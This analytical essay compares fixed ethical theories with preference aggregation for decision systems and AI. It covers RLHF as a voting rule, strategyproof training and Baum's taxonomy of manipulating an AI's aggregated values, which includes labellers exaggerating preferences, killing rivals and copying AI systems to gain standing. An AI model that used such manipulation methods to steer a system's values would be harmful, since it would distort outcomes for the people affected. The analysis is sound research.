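# Is a contest over a few ethical parameters easier to govern than manipulable preference aggregation?

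## The question and the two arguments

A decision system is anything that chooses between options on behalf of other people, such as a parliament, a ministry's spending formula, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions or drives a car. Every such system needs values to determine which outcomes count as better. Its designers can find out what many individuals want and combine the answers, or they can choose an ethical view beforehand and apply it regardless of what people want. Writers on AI have debated this choice since the early 2000s, partly over how well each method resists manipulation.

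One argument for choosing the ethical view beforehand is that collecting preferences gives interested parties many things to manipulate, while a fixed view leaves only a few numbers to fight over, and the fight happens in the open. Critics answer that setting those few numbers can give someone as much power as controlling a whole voting system, and that most of the people whose lives depend on the numbers never hear of them.

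### Values from people and values from a theory

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences or values into one ranking or decision, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. In an election, for example, voters mark ballots and a rule such as majority vote determines the winner.

Chatbot training is an AI example that looks less like an election. Human annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Developers usually regard the fitting as statistics, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it is also a voting rule when annotators disagree. In an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores,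 the standard fitting method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each answer beats a randomly drawn rival.

For example, suppose that of 100 annotators, 60 rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins under majority rule because it beats each rival by 60 to 40. But the reward model ranks Y first, because Y beats a randomly drawn rival 70% of the time (40% against X, 100% against Z), while X does so only 60% of the time. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step changes the rule to one that counts head-to-head wins. X then ranks first, even though the annotators' rankings haven't changed.

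Besides the aggregation rule, designers have to choose whose values to count and how to measure those values. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls these choices standing and measurement. Designers cannot leave them to the process, because someone has to make them before it can start. Elections also depend on an earlier decision about standing. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

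A fixed ethical theory is one that designers choose in advance and that does not change with public opinion. Baum calls such views "predetermined" and gives two examples. Welfarist utilitarianism tells a system to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings, and ecocentric consequentialism tells it to maximise the fitness of ecosystems. In a fixed theory, standing means whose welfare counts. Triage in an emergency department is similar to a fixed theory, because nurses take patients in order of medical urgency and the patients do not vote on that order.

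For the AI version there is a self-driving car. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk each path poses to each road user (the probability of a collision times the expected harm), and drives the cheapest one. Comfort and speed enter the cost, but the ethics sits in the risk part:

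risk cost = w_B × (average risk − responsibility reduction) + w_E × (inequality of risk) + w_M × (worst possible harm)

The responsibility reduction gives somewhat less protection to road users who created the danger themselves. A separate ceiling, the maximum acceptable risk, rules out any path above it unless the car has no alternative. The principles come from moral philosophy and from the recommendations of a European Commission expert group, and no poll could change them. But Geisslinger and colleagues leave the three weights and the ceiling unset. They ran their 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights as an illustration, and wrote that the real values should come from a social consensus among all road users, with user studies as the next step. Setting the values this way is preference aggregation again, on a smaller scale.

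### The number a theory does not supply

A weight like w_E is a free parameter, which is a number that an ethical theory needs to rank options but does not supply. Even "maximise total welfare" has one, which becomes apparent when the welfare arrives at different times.

Take two projects with the same cost. Project A yields 100 units of welfare now. Project B yields 300 units in 50 years. If a unit of welfare counts the same whenever it arrives, B is three times as good. But a decision-maker may mark down future welfare by some percentage a year only because it is later. Economists call this pure time preference and write it δ. With it, B is worth

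300 ÷ (1 + δ)^50

in today's units. B beats A only if that figure is above 100, so only if (1 + δ)^50 is less than 3, and that holds when δ is below about 2.2% a year. At 2%, B is worth about 111 units and wins. At 2.5% it is worth about 87 and loses. Two utilitarians can agree on every fact about both projects, and on the theory, and still pick differently.

Disagreement over the parameter δ is narrower than disagreement over the theory that contains it. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) make this distinction in climate economics, where analysts use a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into a single score. Economists can disagree about the formula's parameters or about the axioms that determine its form. The case for fixed theories assumes that designers have somehow settled the form, so that only the parameters remain in dispute.

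### The argument for a fixed theory

No single text states the whole argument. Assembled from several writers, it runs like this:

1. People can manipulate preference aggregation.
2. What a fixed theory recommends does not depend on what people happen to prefer, so nobody can change the recommendation by changing, hiding or misreporting preferences.
3. A fixed theory leaves only a few numbers open.
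4. Anyone can see and audit a few numbers.
5. So conflict over those numbers is easier to govern than conflict over an aggregate of preferences.

The premises about manipulation and about independence from preferences come from Baum (2024), *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. From here on, as in Baum's paper, "manipulation" means any action that shifts the result towards what the actor wants. Social choice theorists, who study aggregation mathematically, usually use the word only for tactical voting, where a voter misreports a preference to get a better result. Baum's definition includes tactical voting and much else, from loaded survey questions to killing the people who hold rival values.

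The definition also covers things most people would welcome, such as teaching ethics. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and they cannot take it from society's aggregate values, because those are what is being manipulated. Baum infers that AI ethics should not rely on social choice alone, and suggests that designers could even leave it out. Under a framework that gives no weight to a population's values, there is nothing to gain from altering them. Respectable candidates include a utilitarianism that maximises experienced welfare instead of satisfied preferences.

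The step to a few auditable numbers comes instead from the defence of cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on everything a regulation does and compares the totals. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) criticise the practice in *Pricing the Priceless*, but they set out the defence fairly. Environmental decisions rest on work by toxicologists, engineers and lawyers that few outsiders can follow. Supporters believe that costs and benefits give the public a language for the debate, and that the method obliges officials to reveal their assumptions. *Benefit-Cost Analysis as a Check on Administrative Discretion* (2018) presents the method as an answer to a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling someone who acts on your behalf, because an agency has to demonstrate that it is acting in the public interest.

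*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar claim about software. A court often cannot tell whether a human decision-maker discriminated, because human reasons are ambiguous. An algorithm forces its users to be specific, which makes the trade-offs between competing values visible. The paper adds that this gain depends on rules that let outsiders examine the whole decision process.

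That condition weakens the premise that anyone can audit a few numbers, since people can do so only where somebody has a duty to publish them. Even full publication may not make the conflict easier to handle. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle observes that political compromises often survive because nobody spells out the aim. People who disagree about whether prison exists for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it wants to save jobs or get its money back. Using an algorithm requires a weight on each aim, so the parties have to have the argument they had avoided. Coyle allows that this might be healthy in the long run, but making the aims visible would still have created a new conflict.

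### The reply

The reply also has premises, and it too draws on several writers:

1. The numbers decide outcomes: a small change in one of them can reverse a decision.
2. Someone must choose them, since the theory does not.
3. The affected publics, meaning the people whose lives the decision changes, whether or not they had a part in it, do not notice the choice.
4. So whoever sets the numbers holds power comparable to power over an aggregation rule, and holds it with less scrutiny.

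The two projects show that numbers can decide outcomes, because a change of half a percentage point moves the whole budget from B to A. They do not show how often real decisions are that close to a tipping point.

Many economists have tried to avoid choosing the discount rate (the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits are marked down) by taking it from market interest rates, so that society chooses and the analyst only reports. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that the analyst is still making a choice. Market rates reflect only people now alive, and they weight those people by one dollar, one vote. Asking people directly does not help much either. Baum cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue of 41 studies that measured how people discount the future, in which the rates ran from −6% a year to infinity.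 Some of that spread reflects different goods, such as money and health, but much of it seems to reflect the method of measurement. The spread is wide enough that an official who favours a project could find a respectable study to support a rate above or below 2.2%.

If the choice is unavoidable, it matters who makes it. On Baum's account, when designers adopt a predetermined view, the values that count are those of whoever picked it. If a programmer builds an AI and picks its ethics alone, only that programmer's values count.

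The premise about unnoticed numbers is the most contestable. Heinzerling and Ackerman judge the cost-benefit process "neither objective nor transparent". In one of their cases, the US Environmental Protection Agency was analysing limits on arsenic in drinking water and had no figure for the value of avoiding a non-fatal bladder cancer, so its analysts used one for chronic bronchitis. A citizen who saw only the totals could not have guessed this. According to a summary of their report on Global Policy Forum's website, the fault lies in the method's foundations, a series of value judgments that nobody could call objective.

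The case of the British school-leavers whose exams were cancelled in the pandemic counts against this. An algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had predicted, and it marked down many thousands of pupils, particularly at state schools in poor areas. The pupils noticed their lower grades at once, and within days the government dropped the results and awarded the teachers' grades. But Brookings recounts that people learned how the algorithm worked only when officials published it. It had put most weight on each school's past results, so the best pupils at weak schools lost marks because of how earlier pupils had done. The premise probably survives in a narrower form. People notice quickly when a number harms them personally and soon, but they find out about the number itself late. Project B's beneficiaries are 50 years off, so they would have nothing to notice.

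In both arguments, a fixed ethical theory leaves some numbers open, and those numbers matter. The arguments differ on whether people actually inspect the numbers when they can, and whether inspection gives them any control over those numbers.

Baum offers support for both arguments. He suggests that designers could drop social choice, but concedes that every framework may be vulnerable to manipulation at the design stage. Authorised designers can survey the ethically defensible options and pick the one that gives them what they want, and outsiders can hack the system or influence the designers. Some fixed theories can also be manipulated in use. For example, if a system maximises happiness, someone could alter how much happiness beings are able to feel. A fixed theory does prevent manipulation through the population's values. A lobby for project A would gain nothing by persuading voters to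 like A, though it could still get A chosen by having a sympathetic official set δ at 2.5%.

His suggested solution is a hybrid system that would mainly maximise total experienced welfare, and would follow social choice wherever doing so does not significantly reduce that total. The public would get real influence, but a manipulated public could not steer the system into disaster. The design is attractive, but "significantly" is a free parameter too, because somebody has to decide whether the public may vote away 1% of total welfare or 20%.

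### What "easier to govern" means

One kind of conflict can be easier to govern than another in several senses, and the two sides tend to have different senses in mind. Five tests distinguish these senses. The tests can conflict, so a method may pass one because it fails another.

*Resistance to manipulation* is how much money, effort or authority an actor needs to change the result. The test covers designers and officials as well as voters, because a fixed theory would pass by definition if it covered only voters.

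*Detectability of changes* is whether, and how soon, an outsider can tell that someone has changed a number or rule. Outsiders can readily detect a change to a published δ, but they would struggle to detect one in a reward model because, as Halpern and colleagues put it, the training settles trade-offs between people while obscuring how it settled them. Changes to the exam algorithm were also hard to detect, although its weights were ordinary numbers that officials could have released beforehand.

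*Stability* is whether the settings last long enough for people to plan around them or swing whenever someone new takes charge. A wrong setting can also be stable, so *correction of errors* is a separate test of how much time and effort it takes to fix one. The British government could fix its mistake in days because nothing entrenched the algorithm.

The last test is *a say for those affected*. It rests on the intuition behind "no taxation without representation", and it is the main reason people give for preferring aggregation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that an AI's programmers do not deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. Fixed theories start at a large disadvantage on this test, and existing AI systems do not do well on it either. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a voting rule that turns stakeholders' preferences into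 an outcome. It observes that current systems often ignore democratic input or have no channel for it, which it likens to an extreme form of dictatorship. Some of those affected cannot speak under any arrangement. The people who would receive project B's 300 units, for example, may not be born yet. A fixed theory can count their welfare if its designers give them standing and set δ low enough, but an aggregation rule can count their values only if somebody alive today appoints a proxy for them.

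## How preference aggregation can be manipulated

The argument for a fixed theory begins with the claim that people can manipulate preference aggregation. In the 1970s social choice theorists proved a version of this claim for voters who misreport their preferences. The proof doesn't cover some other effective kinds of manipulation, such as redrawing electoral districts, that don't require anyone to lie.

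### Lying on the ballot

A tactical voter might abandon a hopeless favourite for the better of the two front-runners. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better result by voting tactically, whatever ballots the others cast. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that no voting rule is both strategyproof and non-dictatorial if at least three different options can win (as stated in Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

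The theorem has four conditions:

- Voters may rank the options in any order. The theorem does not apply where preferences are known to follow some pattern. For example, if people are choosing a point on a scale and their preferences are single-peaked, picking the median of their favourite points is strategyproof.
- The rule picks one winner and leaves nothing to chance. Drawing one ballot from a hat and electing its first choice is strategyproof, because your ballot only matters if it comes out of the hat, and then you want your real favourite on it. Gibbard later showed that lotteries offer little else. A strategyproof lottery has to be a mixture of dictatorships and of rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.
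- At least three options can win. Between two options, majority rule is strategyproof, since voting for the one you like less can only help it.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning one fixed voter whose first choice always wins. Dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence.

The standard way of fitting a reward model imitates the Borda count, which meets all four conditions and so cannot be strategyproof. With three options, the Borda count gives a voter's first choice 2 points, the second choice 1 and the last choice none. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins by 7 points to 6. If one A supporter moves B from second place to last, A and B tie at 6.

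| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| One A supporter moves B to last | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| All three A supporters move B to last | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Both B supporters respond by putting C first | 6 | 2 | 7 |

After one lie, A and B are tied. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, A wins, and the liar gets their first choice instead of their second.

The lower rows show how this can backfire. If all three A supporters move B to last, C gains the points that B loses. The two B supporters, who like A least, can then put C first and make C the winner, which is the worst result for the A supporters. A single lie would achieve nothing if there were a third B supporter. B would then lead by 9 to 6, and all three A supporters would have to move B to last just to force a tie.

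The theorem guarantees only that any non-dictatorial rule of this kind has at least one combination of ballots at which at least one voter would gain by lying. Such combinations might be common or very rare, and the voter might have to know every other ballot to recognise one. The lie also doesn't necessarily make the group worse off. In the example, A beats both B and C head-to-head by three votes to two, so the lie produced the winner that majority rule would have chosen.

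### Changing the voters, the questions or the count

Baum thinks social choice theorists have concentrated too much on tactical voting. His taxonomy starts from the three choices behind any aggregate: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. For each, he asks how somebody could corrupt it, either while designers are setting the rules or once the system is in use.

| | In design | In use |
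|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals, keep them from voting, or create supporters |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions or leave out options | Spread propaganda, force rivals to assimilate, vote tactically |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | No entry, because Baum treats tampering with the count as a change to the design |

The grimmest manipulations change who has standing, meaning whose values count. Someone who wants an AI to follow one ethical view could kill everyone who holds another, leaving only the survivors' values to represent society. A rule that counts everyone alive doesn't prevent this, since the dead have no standing. Baum expects the general prohibition on murder to deter most people, and usually only states can kill on the necessary scale. But he imagines two countries, one investing in AI and the other in weapons. If the first builds a very powerful AI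 that follows the values of all living humans, the second can take control of it by wiping out the people who built it. The armed country could also disastrously misjudge the consequences of such an attack, since governments considered nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered nuclear winter.

Past killings also bias the result, although nobody committed them for that purpose. Indigenous peoples would make up far more of the population of the Americas if genocide and imported disease had not killed so many of them. Baum notes that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. An AI that polled today's population would underrepresent those values.

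Less violent methods also work. People have kept opponents from the polls by threatening them, and could also do so by giving them the wrong polling day or refusing them time off work. Governments have used fertility policy and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations, which takes decades. If AI systems ever gain standing, their owner could change the make-up of the electorate quickly by copying software onto more hardware. In a town of 10,000 voters, 10,001 copies would be a majority. A single cyberattack might then change the values of every copy, and Baum suggests that this vulnerability could be a reason to deny such systems standing.

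Measurement is easier to manipulate. Designers can write loaded questions or leave an option off the list. Once the system is running, outsiders can spread disinformation or feed the system adversarial input, which is data altered so that a machine-learning system misreads it. Voters can also distort the measurement of their own values by voting tactically. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only tactical voting, which is one entry in one cell of the table.

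Baum wrote the taxonomy as a "red team" exercise, a deliberate search for weaknesses, and does not estimate how likely each manipulation is or what resources it would take. He also saw little need to protect the AI systems of 2024 against manipulation, since the few that aggregated people's values existed mainly for research and had little effect. He seems to have underestimated that need if Halpern and colleagues are right that fitting a reward model to disagreeing annotators is already a form of voting. The most important entries in the taxonomy would then be the mundane ones, such as which annotators a company hires, what it asks them, and whether they answer honestly.

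### Strategic feedback in AI training

Developers call training on annotators' comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To fit the reward model, they assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that labellers, or annotators, choose the higher-scoring answer more often, but not always:

probability of choosing a over b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

When two options have equal scores, a labeller has a 50% probability of choosing either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% probability of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The developers find the scores that best fit the recorded choices. More consistent choices lead to a larger estimated gap, so labellers can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same option more consistently than their true preference would lead them to.

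Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate each labeller's preferences separately before combining them. They assume that the value a labeller places on an answer is a weighted sum of known features. In one of their examples, there are two features, say brevity and warmth, and two labellers, who each care about only one of them. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, and answer Y scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, X is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in total and Y is worth 0.75, so the model learns to give X.

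Now the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. X appears to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to 0.5 while Y's stays at 0.75, and the model learns to give Y. The first labeller's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A single liar can do much more damage than this. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, all the other labellers want one answer, and the strategic labeller would gain a tiny amount from a second. The strategic labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature of the second answer that nobody values. The method then picks the second answer, and almost all the welfare is lost.

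However, the construction depends on each honest labeller having so weak a preference that all of them together barely match the strongest preference one person can report. With 101 labellers, each of the 100 honest ones would have a preference one hundredth as strong as the maximum the method allows. If they felt strongly, one liar could not outweigh them. The proof also concerns one published method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, whereas developers typically pool everyone's labels without estimating individual preferences.

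Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any training method that fully removes the incentive to lie (a strategyproof method) can end up with just 1/k of the achievable welfare when there are k labellers. Their proof turns an election into a training problem, so that a strategyproof training method would yield a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must have a dictator or choose between only two options. Suppose one of 100 labellers is the dictator, and the dictator's favourite answer is worthless to the other 99. Those 99 all love another answer, which the dictator finds almost as good. The method picks the dictator's favourite, which yields 1 unit of welfare, although the other answer would yield nearly 100.

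To get better results, their own method permits a small incentive to lie. It estimates the weight each labeller puts on each feature, then uses the median weight for each feature instead of the total. A labeller who is already above the median cannot raise it by exaggerating. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method allows for a range of possible medians and trains the model to do well under the least favourable one. The method is only approximately strategyproof because errors in the estimates can leave a small gain from lying. The bound on that gain halves when each labeller judges four times as many comparisons.

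The method is expensive in data. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the bound on lost welfare is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of labellers and n the number of comparisons each one judges. More labellers shrink the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant with ten times as many labellers, a developer would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each, or a thousand times as many in all. These are upper bounds, so a real system might need far fewer, but Kleine Buening and colleagues offer theory only and do not test the method on real labellers.

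The assumptions are also demanding. The developer must be able to set every feature independently, which is impossible for a pair like brevity and thoroughness, and the median must be close to the average. Suppose 70 of 100 labellers give a feature a weight of +0.1 and the other 30, who feel strongly, give it −1. The median is +0.1 but the average is −0.23, so the median rule would push the model in the direction that lowers total welfare. Finally, the guarantee covers only one labeller acting alone, so a company that controlled more than half of the labellers could set the median.

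### Voting issue by issue

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine preferences once people have reported them, leaving aside the problem of estimating them. They too assume that preferences are weighted sums of features. Under that restriction, an aggregation rule can be fully strategyproof without a fixed dictator.

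One solution is to treat each choice the model will face as a separate issue with two sides, and to count each person's report only as a vote for one side. Any voting rule works, including majority rule, as long as extra votes for a side never hurt it and a unanimous vote always wins. Exaggerating is useless because votes don't record how strongly people prefer a side, and lying about an issue can only worsen the liar's result on that issue.

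Another solution is random dictatorship, in which the system draws a person at random and makes the choice that person would make. If 70 of 100 people prefer the shorter of two answers, the model gives the shorter one 70% of the time. Developers would need only one model, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model giving varied answers can produce the same average effect on everyone's welfare as 100 separate models, or come as close to it as developers like.

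In the example with brevity and warmth, random dictatorship would give X and Y half the time each. Average total satisfaction would be 0.875, compared with 1 for always giving X. The first labeller has no reason to lie, since they already get Y whenever the draw picks them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss using four sets of recorded choices, including those of 19 participants in a food-donation programme and 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers.

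| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

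The loss is the shortfall from the highest total welfare any model could achieve, and it grows as people disagree more. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe it as limited, which seems fair for the kidney data, but 41.8% seems too large for that description. In theory the loss has no upper limit. It becomes extreme when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, a pattern they did not find in these datasets. Random dictatorship is only one strategyproof rule, though, and another, majority voting on each issue, might lose less welfare. The calculations are also based on the assumption that the recorded choices are honest, so they measure how much welfare is lost by protecting against lying, but not how much lying that protection would prevent.

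Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is surprisingly strategyproof in an idealised case where labellers make no random errors and the deployed model faces the same mix of questions that they judged. Each label then counts only as a vote on one question. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed to be manipulable also take account of how strongly each labeller seems to feel, so a labeller can gain by exaggerating.

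This result is harder to reconcile with the Borda count, which pooled training imitates and which voters can manipulate. The explanation seems to be how developers use the fitted scores. If a chatbot always gives the top-ranked answer, a labeller can help A by ranking B last, as in the five-voter election. But if it chooses between two answers at a time, with odds that reflect the labels, a labeller who lies about B and C makes it more likely to give the one they like less whenever it chooses between those two. Real chatbots fit neither case exactly, since they compose replies from a vast number of possibilities.

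Even a strategyproof rule leaves power with its designers. In a random dictatorship, somebody has to set each person's chance of being drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and point out that developers already make them implicitly when they recruit labellers. A developer who gives every labeller the same chance but recruits 60% of them from one country gives that country 60% of the draws, which can change the model even if every labeller is honest.

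### Redrawing the districts

Gerrymandering, or drawing electoral districts to favour one side, gives designers the same kind of power over an election. In a hypothetical election with five districts of ten voters each, 20 voters support party P and 30 support party Q. If P draws the map, it can put six of its supporters in each of three districts and one in each of the other two. It then wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. But its majorities are thin, and if two P supporters in each of those three districts switch sides, Q wins all five seats.

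In the United States, parties have recently redrawn electoral districts openly for their own advantage. States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Trump urged Republican-run states to redraw theirs early, to help the party keep its majority in the House of Representatives at the 2026 midterm elections. Texas went first. By June 2026, according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), eight states had new maps that Republicans thought could gain them up to 16 seats. Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in California and Utah. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

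Neither party hid what it was doing, so other people had time to react. Some legislators defied their own party. Republican maps in Indiana and South Carolina and a Democratic map in Maryland all passed the lower chamber but died in the state senate.

Court rulings helped both parties. Missouri's supreme court kept a new Republican map out of the midterms until voters could decide on it, and the US Supreme Court upheld that ruling, according to NPR's *Missouri voters turn down a Republican-backed congressional map* (2026). A successful lawsuit in Utah led to a Democratic-leaning district around Salt Lake City, as Cameron reports in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026). But Virginia's supreme court threw out a Democratic map that voters had approved. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had protected districts with Black majorities, and several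 Southern states then adopted maps that favoured Republicans.

Voters sometimes approved gerrymandering. Californians approved a Democratic map in response to Texas, but Missourians rejected their state's Republican map by 62% to 38%, as Rosenbaum reports in *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A* (2026). On the same day, Maryland's voters approved an amendment that allows Democratic leaders to redraw the state's districts before 2028.

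Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats in the midterms, including four of the five Texas seats that Republicans had redrawn to capture, according to NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026). The map-makers had relied on Trump's 2024 voters staying loyal. Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* cites estimates that Trump would have taken over 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the redrawn districts. That lead is normally fairly safe, but many voters, including Hispanic voters, had since turned away from the party. Democrats did better with their own map in California, where The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* lists Democratic wins in all five redrawn seats.

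The new maps shifted the midterm result in the Republicans' favor, although the swing in public opinion shifted it much more. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, finds that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. That is the right comparison for judging a manipulation, even though the Republican efforts fell far short of the party's hopes and NPR concluded that they had largely failed. *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, published by The Downballot, a site that supports Democratic redraws, offers a measure that doesn't depend on the midterm vote. Trump would have carried 230 districts under the 2024 maps and 234 under the 2026 ones.

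Being visible did not get the new maps corrected quickly either. Courts stopped those in Missouri and Virginia, but most of the others stayed in force for the election. The most likely remedy now is more gerrymandering. New York's Democrats have taken a first step towards redrawing their districts for 2028, and Rosenbaum notes that Missouri's Republicans could try again in 2027.

The legislators changed the outcome by deciding which voters would share a district. This didn't require anyone to vote tactically. In a race between two candidates, a voter can never do better than to vote honestly, so the race is strategyproof.

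### Which part of the premise survives

People can manipulate preference aggregation, but the evidence is strongest for manipulation by designers and officials. Participants can gain by lying under the Borda count and under training methods that rely on reported strengths of preference. Designers can reduce that problem by ignoring strength of preference, using a median or leaving some decisions to chance, if they accept the loss of welfare. A better voting rule does not stop the people who choose the voters, the questions or the districts from manipulating the result.

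A fixed ethical theory would stop manipulation through the population's values, although someone could still feed it false information about welfare. Its designers would also have to decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it. The fact that preference aggregation can be manipulated therefore supports a fixed theory only to the extent that its designers have fewer such decisions to make than the designers of an aggregation rule.

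## How many numbers a fixed ethical theory leaves open

Climate economists use a form of utilitarianism that can be written in two lines and has two free parameters. But to rank real options with it, a designer also needs a measure of welfare, a rule about who counts, and hundreds of smaller numbers. An ecocentric theory needs a comparable list.

### A utilitarian formula

Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, set out the economists' formula. In simplified notation it is

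W = the sum, over all people, years and scenarios, of p × U(c) ÷ (1 + δ)^t

U(c) = c^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η), or ln c when η = 1

W is total welfare. Each c is one person's consumption in year t under one scenario, and p is that scenario's probability. U converts consumption into welfare. Dividing by (1 + δ)^t gives later welfare less weight, as with projects A and B.

The parameter η, inequality aversion, sets how fast an extra unit of income loses value as a person gets richer. At η = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. At η = 1, equal percentage changes in income count equally, so a $10 loss to someone who lives on $100 is as bad as a $1,000 loss to someone who lives on $10,000. As η grows without limit, only the poorest person matters.

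The same parameter, η, also sets an attitude to risk. If a person has an equal chance of consuming 50 or 150, then at η = 1 this prospect is worth as much as a certain 86.6 (the square root of 50 × 150), which is 13.4 less than the average of 100. If instead one person consumes 50 and another 150, the formula treats this as equivalent to both consuming 86.6, so the inequality is as bad as losing 13.4 units per person. Since future people will probably be richer than we are, a higher η also gives their gains less weight. Somebody could reasonably care a lot about inequality and very little about risk, but the formula has only one number for both.

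Analysts often avoid this by averaging before they apply η. If they average the two scenarios first, the person appears to consume a safe 100, and the risk no longer counts as a loss. Averaging across people hides inequality in the same way. The social cost of carbon is the estimated present value, in money, of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Zito Guerriero and colleagues found that almost 40% of studies of it published between 2000 and 2005 gave extra weight to losses in poorer places, compared with fewer than 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025. Averaging doesn't change δ or η, so a reader who checks only those two numbers will miss it.

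Health economists make a similar assumption about risk. As Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, the standard method treats one certain extra year of life as equal to a 50% chance of two, although studies consistently find that people don't value the two equally.

### Weights for states of health

The formula measures welfare by consumption, so it would count a blind person and a sighted person with the same income as equally well off. A designer who rejects that has to pick another measure, such as happiness, satisfied preferences or health, and then decide whom to ask. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that people who become paraplegic suffer badly at first but adapt more than outsiders expect. Paralysis would therefore probably get a smaller weight if the designer asked patients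 rather than the general public.

Health researchers have already built a large set of weights. The Global Burden of Disease study measures lost health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. A year with an illness counts as a fraction of a DALY. That fraction is the illness's disability weight, which ranges from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The 2015 round used weights for 235 health states, according to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*. Researchers then use expert opinion to match each disease to the state that fits it best, as *Ignored and undervalued in public health* describes. This adds hundreds of choices, since *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* covers 371 conditions with non-fatal effects.

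The weights have changed a great deal. In the 1990s a panel of ten health experts valued 483 states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. After criticism of that method, the study switched to surveys of the general public, which have now included over 60,000 people. Respondents read about two imaginary people and say which is healthier. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* lists the old and new weights. The weight for infertility fell from 0.180 to 0.011, the weight for severe diarrhoea rose from 0.119 to 0.281, and the weight for blindness from cataract fell from 0.600 to 0.195.

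*The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* estimates that cataract accounted for 17 million blind people in 2020. That is about 10.2 million DALYs a year at the old weight and 3.3 million at the new one. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* attributes the drop to the question. Many respondents thought that blind people were perfectly healthy and just couldn't see. Both the question and the respondents had changed, so the wording may not explain the whole drop, but it plainly matters. The World Health Organization later settled on a weight of 0.338. When researchers later surveyed four European countries, they rewrote some of the descriptions, for instance by adding social isolation to the one for severe hearing loss, and the weights moved in the direction they expected.

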